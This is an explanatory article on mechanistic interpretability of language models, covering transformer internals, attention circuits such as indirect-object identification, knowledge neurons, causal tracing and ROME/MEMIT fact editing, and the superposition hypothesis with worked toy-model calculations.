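# Mechanistic interpretability of large language models: knowledge neurons, superposition, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

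## What does it mean to explain a language model from the inside?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding its parts and working out what each one computes. A large language model contains billions of numerical weights. Developers don't set these weights by hand but use training to adjust them until the model predicts text well, so they can read every number in the model and still not know how it arrives at an answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

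Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin". It may reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin in training. The output is the same either way. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes the computation the model performs, rather than just one that gives the same output. Checking whether an explanation is faithful therefore requires examining the model's internals.

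### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. From then on, each token position carries a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

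A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward or MLP block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $l$ as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every block. A researcher can take this sum apart term by term.

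The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "is". The MLP blocks work on each position separately, so they cannot fetch anything from the position of "Dallas". Attention heads do that. A head computes a query from the residual stream at "is" and a key from each position up to and including it. It then compares the query with the keys to get a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and writes a weighted sum of what it has read:

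$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A$ determines which positions the head reads from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up, so researchers can study each head alone. GPT-2 small, the model most often studied in early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

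After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. "Austin" is the most probable next token if its logit is the highest.

### What an MLP neuron adds

The hidden units of an MLP block are its neurons. In the older design, neuron $k$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, $a_k$, and the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in that proportion:

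$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_k a_k\, w_{\text{out},k}, \qquad a_k = \text{ReLU}(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x)$$

Training fixes the neuron's output vector, but its activation changes with every input. The input therefore affects how much of that vector a neuron of this kind adds to the residual stream, but not the vector's direction. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per dimension of the residual stream as typical, and the model in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) has 18,944 neurons in each layer.

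Current models mostly use a different design. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) traces it to Dauphin and colleagues, who introduced gating for convolutional language models, and to Shazeer, who later tried several variants in transformers. The Llama, OLMo and Qwen models use the variant called SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses a close relative. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of reading weights, and its activation is a product:

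$$a_k = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},k} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gate's dot product is 3 and the input's is 2, the activation is about 5.7, because Swish(3) is about 2.86. If the input's dot product is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, so the same neuron can add or subtract its output vector. Swish is also slightly negative when the gate's dot product is negative. For example, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, which gives the activation the opposite sign from the input's dot product, though this effect is smaller.

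Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" by firing negatively. It does so if time-related words are among the likely continuations but "when" is not yet one of them. If the time-related words are missing too, it fires positively and makes "when" even less likely. They chose their examples for being easy to interpret, so this neuron is little evidence of how interpretable the average one is. The sign is also partly a convention, because flipping the signs of both the input weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. But the two cases still need separate descriptions, so *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes each neuron's positive and negative firing separately.

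### Features, directions and circuits

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, at OpenAI. They defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a number that varies with some property of the input, such as the presence of a curve at a particular angle. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, which can be pictured as an arrow in the space of all possible activations. A dot product measures how much of that direction an activation contains. The simplest direction is a single neuron. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

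They then made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. They demanded more evidence for individual features, and gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For one of these arguments, they set a detector's weights by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the result closely mimicked the original.

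Researchers look for meaning in directions as well as in single neurons, partly because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they called such neurons polysemantic. Transformers provide another reason. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. There is more reason to expect this of individual MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result.

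Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the programme to language models in 2021. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and acknowledged having had much less success understanding MLP blocks. Later authors have used "circuit" more loosely than Olah did, to mean any set of connected components, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

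### Reading a direction as words

The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into scores for words, but researchers can also apply it at earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense, while later ones produced rough guesses of the right kind of word and then better guesses. For the text "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an intermediate guess was "million". In most cases, the model's eventual answer was already among the highest-scoring words by the middle layers.

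The lens works as well as it does because each layer adds a modest change to a shared vector, so the same directions tend to stay in use throughout the model. But Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method unreliable on some other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing readable before layer 21. They trained a small translation step for each layer, which recovered sensible guesses at much earlier layers.

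The same method works on a fixed direction, such as a neuron's output vector. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the words the neuron promotes, and reversing the signs gives those it suppresses. Gerstner and Schütze used this, along with examples of text on which each neuron fired strongly, to identify the "when" neuron. The method works best for directions close to the output. A direction that matters only because a later layer uses it may not resemble any word, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

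A probe is a narrower test, which shows whether particular information is present in a model's activations. The researcher collects activations, labels them (say, by whether the city in the prompt is in Texas) and trains a simple classifier to recover the label. If the classifier does well on new prompts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably also recover the first letter of "Dallas" from the residual stream at that word, though the letter has no bearing on the capital of Texas. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, makes the related point that researchers must choose the labels in advance, so a probe may reflect their categories better than the model's own working. To establish whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see how the output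 responds.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The crudest change is ablation, which switches a component off to see what breaks. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but the component may never output zero in normal operation, and later layers may rely on its usual average. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which fixes the output at its average over some set of inputs. The choice of method can change the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling (substituting values from other inputs) gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

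Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, records an activation from the second run, and inserts it into the first, leaving everything the prompts share unchanged. For example, if the first prompt mentions Dallas and the second mentions Oakland, and the patch changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", then the patched activation carries the difference between the prompts.

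In steering, the researcher sets an activation to a chosen value or adds a chosen direction, then observes the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, steered a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions of the Dallas type, scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which is good evidence that the neuron affects the answer. Steering with much larger values is harder to interpret because it can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

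### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early use of these tests on a language model. It studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The answer is a single token and easy to score, which helps explain why researchers still use the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

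For the patches, Wang and colleagues used activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which removes the information needed to choose. They also restricted each patch to particular routes through the network, which they called path patching. They began with the direct route from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect, and three of these attended to "Mary" and copied it. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced where those three attended. By continuing backwards in this way, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

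| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the last position, where it turns attention away from "John" |
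| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

In effect, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. If it separates the names by detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

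When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. From ablation alone, one would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Such redundancy also makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it. They called this faithfulness, in a narrower sense than the one above. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so they also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when they removed heads at random or a group at a time. However, a deliberate search for combinations that would fail the test found sets of heads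 whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

The account also covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these layers together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out what these layers contribute.

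## Are facts stored in particular neurons?

The indirect-object circuit shows how GPT-2 small copies a name that already appears in the prompt, but not how a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", a word that has to come from the weights. Researchers looked for facts in the MLP layers first because these layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, while attention heads mostly move information between positions.

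### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP layer as a kind of lookup table. A neuron's input weights act as a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. The neuron's activation measures how well the input matches its key. Unlike an ordinary lookup table, which returns the value for one key, the layer matches many keys to different degrees and returns a weighted sum of their values.

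To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning were more common in higher layers, where one neuron in layer 16 fired on text about television shows. This is good evidence about the text that activates a neuron most strongly, but the students did not look at weaker activations.

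The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix to find the word it promoted most, then checked whether that word came next in the text that most strongly activated the neuron. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and agreement reached only 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so the link is real, but few neurons simply pair a pattern with the next word.

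A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the word the whole layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron in it. The layer's output usually combined the values of many neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their dataset covered 27,738 facts, with an average of about nine differently worded templates for each type of fact.

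For each prompt, they scored every neuron by its effect on the correct answer. Let $\bar a_k$ be the neuron's normal activation and $P(a)$ the probability of the correct answer when the researcher fixes that activation at $a$. The score, which comes from a method called integrated gradients, is

$$\text{Attr}(k) = \bar a_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_k)}{\partial a_k}\, d\alpha .$$

The formula raises the activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. For a single neuron, the exact integral equals $P(\bar a_k) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from zero-ablating that neuron.

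The researchers kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score for the prompt. Some of these might respond to grammar or to a particular word, so they kept only the neurons that recurred across most paraphrases of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The number is small partly because, for each type of fact, they adjusted the share of paraphrases in which a neuron had to recur until the average fell between two and five.

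Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only because they fired strongly had almost no effect. The 29% drop partly reflects how the neurons were chosen, since the attribution score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Suppression also left 71% of the original probability, so these neurons can't be the only place where BERT stores the fact.

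Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. The neurons fired far more on text that contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked) than on text that contained only the subject. For the Dublin fact, they responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". A neuron that stores Ireland's capital would behave this way, but so would one that responds to the phrase "capital of Ireland".

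Editing the neurons had mixed results. To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's top choice 34.4% of the time, but never when they edited random neurons instead. They also tried to erase whole types of fact by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. When they targeted places of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) roughly doubled on those facts and rose by only 1.1% on other types.

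However, a model may still contain the knowledge even when its predictions get worse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the newer "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Dai and colleagues worked only with one-word answers. Chen, Dejl and Toni later designed a method for finding relevant neurons in models such as Llama and Mistral, which generate text from left to right, and extended the search to free-form answers.

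### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question through whole layers. They studied the largest GPT-2 with a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
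3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its original value and measure how much of the probability returns.

If $P_*$ is the probability of the right answer in the noisy run, the indirect effect of an activation $h$ is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{restore } h} - P_* .$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. This was surprising because that token can come well before the position where the model predicts the answer. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

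They then repeated the test with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their noisy values. Restoring an early layer now helped little, while restoring a later layer helped about as much as before. This suggests that the middle MLP layers compute something from the subject's name that the model needs for its answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

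Dai and colleagues had found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. The two methods were applied to different models, and they also examined different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while causal tracing also covers the subject. Researchers using causal tracing often restore several neighbouring layers at once, so a trace identifies a region of the model rather than an exact location.

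### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If the middle MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing their weights. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters a single matrix $W$, whose columns are the output vectors of one layer's neurons. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME uses two vectors. The key $k_*$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

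The new matrix $\hat W$ has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly the neurons tend to fire together. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as required. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The edit is "rank-one" because it adds a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ to each neuron's output vector. ROME therefore treats the whole layer as the memory, whereas Dai and colleagues changed only a handful of neurons.

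Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, to test whether an edit still holds when the fact is reworded and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris shouldn't also place other Seattle landmarks there. The table gives results for the largest GPT-2 on 7,500 edits. The first two columns of figures show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, and the last shows how often similar subjects kept their correct answer.

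| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns, and editing knowledge neurons barely worked on this model. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about him collaborating with a fellow physician but still treated Robert Millikan as a physicist. However, human evaluators found text from the ROME-edited model somewhat less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning.

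### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts thousands together. Its update to a single layer solves a similar least-squares problem for a whole batch of keys:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the difference between the desired outputs for those keys and the layer's current outputs, and $C_0$ represents the memories to preserve. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest.

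After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model's top prediction was the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the prompts were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row severely damaged the model, which then gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time and had 0.9% accuracy on unrelated facts.

MEMIT had the advantage of making all its changes in one batch, but in practice corrections tend to arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested it on GPT-J by applying edits one after another, using 2,000 examples from CounterFact. Performance on similar subjects declined continuously as the edits accumulated. MEMIT was less likely than ROME to ruin the model with a single bad edit, but less reliable at inserting the new fact.

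### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence for their account of where facts are stored. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and tried to edit it at nine layers. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact.

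They found no such relationship. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked.

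One reason for caution is that ROME achieved at least 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also changed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to recover the true answer. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but ignoring it and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

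This is less puzzling because every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edited layer can add a strong enough signal for "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle", wherever "Seattle" came from. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but it is weak evidence that the original answer was stored there. Hase and colleagues still considered causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is located, but they objected to using it to choose where to edit.

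Niu and colleagues raise a different objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns of language, which can look like facts but do not amount to knowledge. Using the same kinds of method, they could locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, much as others had located and edited facts. In the case of the Dublin neurons, patterns of language and knowledge are hard to tell apart.

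The way edits generalise supports this more sceptical reading. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" untouched, so altering both takes two edits. An edit should also change the facts it implies. For example, a model that places the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Cohen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits like ROME's seem to change what the model retrieves when it reads a particular name, without necessarily changing its other statements to match.

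### Recall in stages

Later work turned from where a fact is stored to how the model retrieves it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and observed when the model's answers got worse. They described three stages. Early MLP layers first add many properties of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, such as "is in the country of", then moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract the property that fits the relation. On this account, the middle layers that causal tracing identifies supply a broad set of associations, and the model selects among them later.

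Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), found that the last stage also combines many partial contributions. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads promote things associated with the Colosseum, whether or not they are countries. Others promote countries in general, and MLP layers add their own contributions. Suppose the subject adds 3 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 3 to the logits of both "Italy" and "France". "Italy" leads each rival by 3, so it is about 20 times as probable as either. No component in this example has to contain the complete fact that the Colosseum is in Italy.

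The early lookup proved harder to take apart. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a 2.8-billion-parameter model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They showed that early MLP layers turn the athlete's name into a representation of the sport, but they could not break this step down into neurons with understandable roles.

Tests on newer models have made individual neurons look more useful again, though not as places where single facts are stored. Arora and colleagues changed capitals to states in a model's answers about many different places by steering one neuron, so that neuron can't be storing a fact about any one of them. It seems more likely to affect which of several known facts the model reports.

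In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied fact recall by examining both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their hypotheses partly by switching neurons off. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with the earlier evidence that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so its parts were still interpretable.

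One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts. The answer to one is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the answer to the other is John, the traditional author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron's activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John". Passwords and the Bible have no obvious connection in that text, but the neuron contributes the same thing to the output in both cases. It contains neither fact in full. Other parts of the model must recognise the program or the Gospel, and the neuron then helps to produce the name that the two answers share.

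## Why would one neuron respond to unrelated things?

The "John" neuron makes the same contribution to the output on two unrelated subjects. For many neurons, nothing similar connects the things they respond to. The best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether it might detect something that cats and cars share. They generated images designed to activate the neuron, and these showed whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

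*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) credits Nguyen and colleagues with the first report of polysemantic neurons in machine learning, in 2016. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. Polysemantic neurons are a particular problem for researchers trying to read circuits from weights. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider individually.

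### The superposition hypothesis

Olah and colleagues based their explanation on another part of the same network, InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that identifies cars by detecting windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, Olah and colleagues thought the mixing probably served a purpose, and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them by the combination of active neurons.

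According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are not all at right angles to one another. If a layer represents 10,000 features with 4,000 neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one by the direction (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but the first neuron responds to both features. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe.

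### How many directions fit?

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length one is a sum of $m$ terms, each about $1/m$ in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The terms mostly cancel, leaving a dot product with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. In the 1,600 dimensions of the largest GPT-2, that is 0.025.

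Larger dot products are rare. The chance that a random pair has a dot product above $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $n$ vectors form about $n^2/2$ pairs, it is possible to keep every pair within this limit as long as

$$n < e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

With 1,600 dimensions and a limit of 0.2, this gives about 8.9 million directions, with every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that count, to about 79 trillion. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the standard result behind this exponential growth.

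The drawback of superposition is interference. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, but this also picks up a little of every other active feature. If the directions are random in $m$ dimensions and $k$ other features are active at full strength, the noise is about $\sqrt{k/m}$ of the signal. With 1,600 dimensions, 20 active features produce noise of about 11%, while 1,600 active features produce as much noise as signal. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Many features of language are plausibly sparse. For example, few tokens refer to any particular person, and a model may store facts about people who come up less than once in a million tokens.

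### A model small enough to understand

This shows that there is room for superposition, but not that training produces it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using very small networks and artificial data. Artificial data let them choose the features, whereas nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model.

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is present with probability $p$, in which case its value is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

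$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

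The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference between them. In this linear version, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, if feature $i$ alone is present at full strength, its interference in output $j$ adds $I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$ to the loss. Negative interference adds nothing, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias $b_j$ lets the ReLU remove small amounts of positive interference too.

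### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features and only one dimension to store them in. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other.

One option is to point them in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is absent, then $h$ is 0.8. The outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. Errors occur only when both features are present. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0.3, then $h$ is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3. In general, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such values is 1/6, so the expected cost is

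$$p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

The other option is to store only the first feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, and always guess the mean of the second, which is $p/2$. The first output is then always right, and the cost is the variance of the second feature:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing the dimension produces less error than dropping a feature when $p$ is below 4/7. If each feature is present 10% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0033 and dropping a feature gives 0.0308, about nine times as much. If both features are always present, sharing gives an error of 0.333 and dropping one gives 0.083.

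### Phase changes

The option with the lower loss changes abruptly at $p = 4/7$. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning into ice.

The threshold also depends on importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I \le 1$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $p = 4I/(2+5I)$. A feature a tenth as important as its partner has to be present less than 16% of the time for sharing to be worthwhile, because sharing also causes errors in the more important feature.

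Elhage and colleagues trained small networks across a wide range of sparsity and relative importance. As their theory predicted, each network ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. These results gave them some hope that superposition could be eliminated, since under some conditions it doesn't occur.

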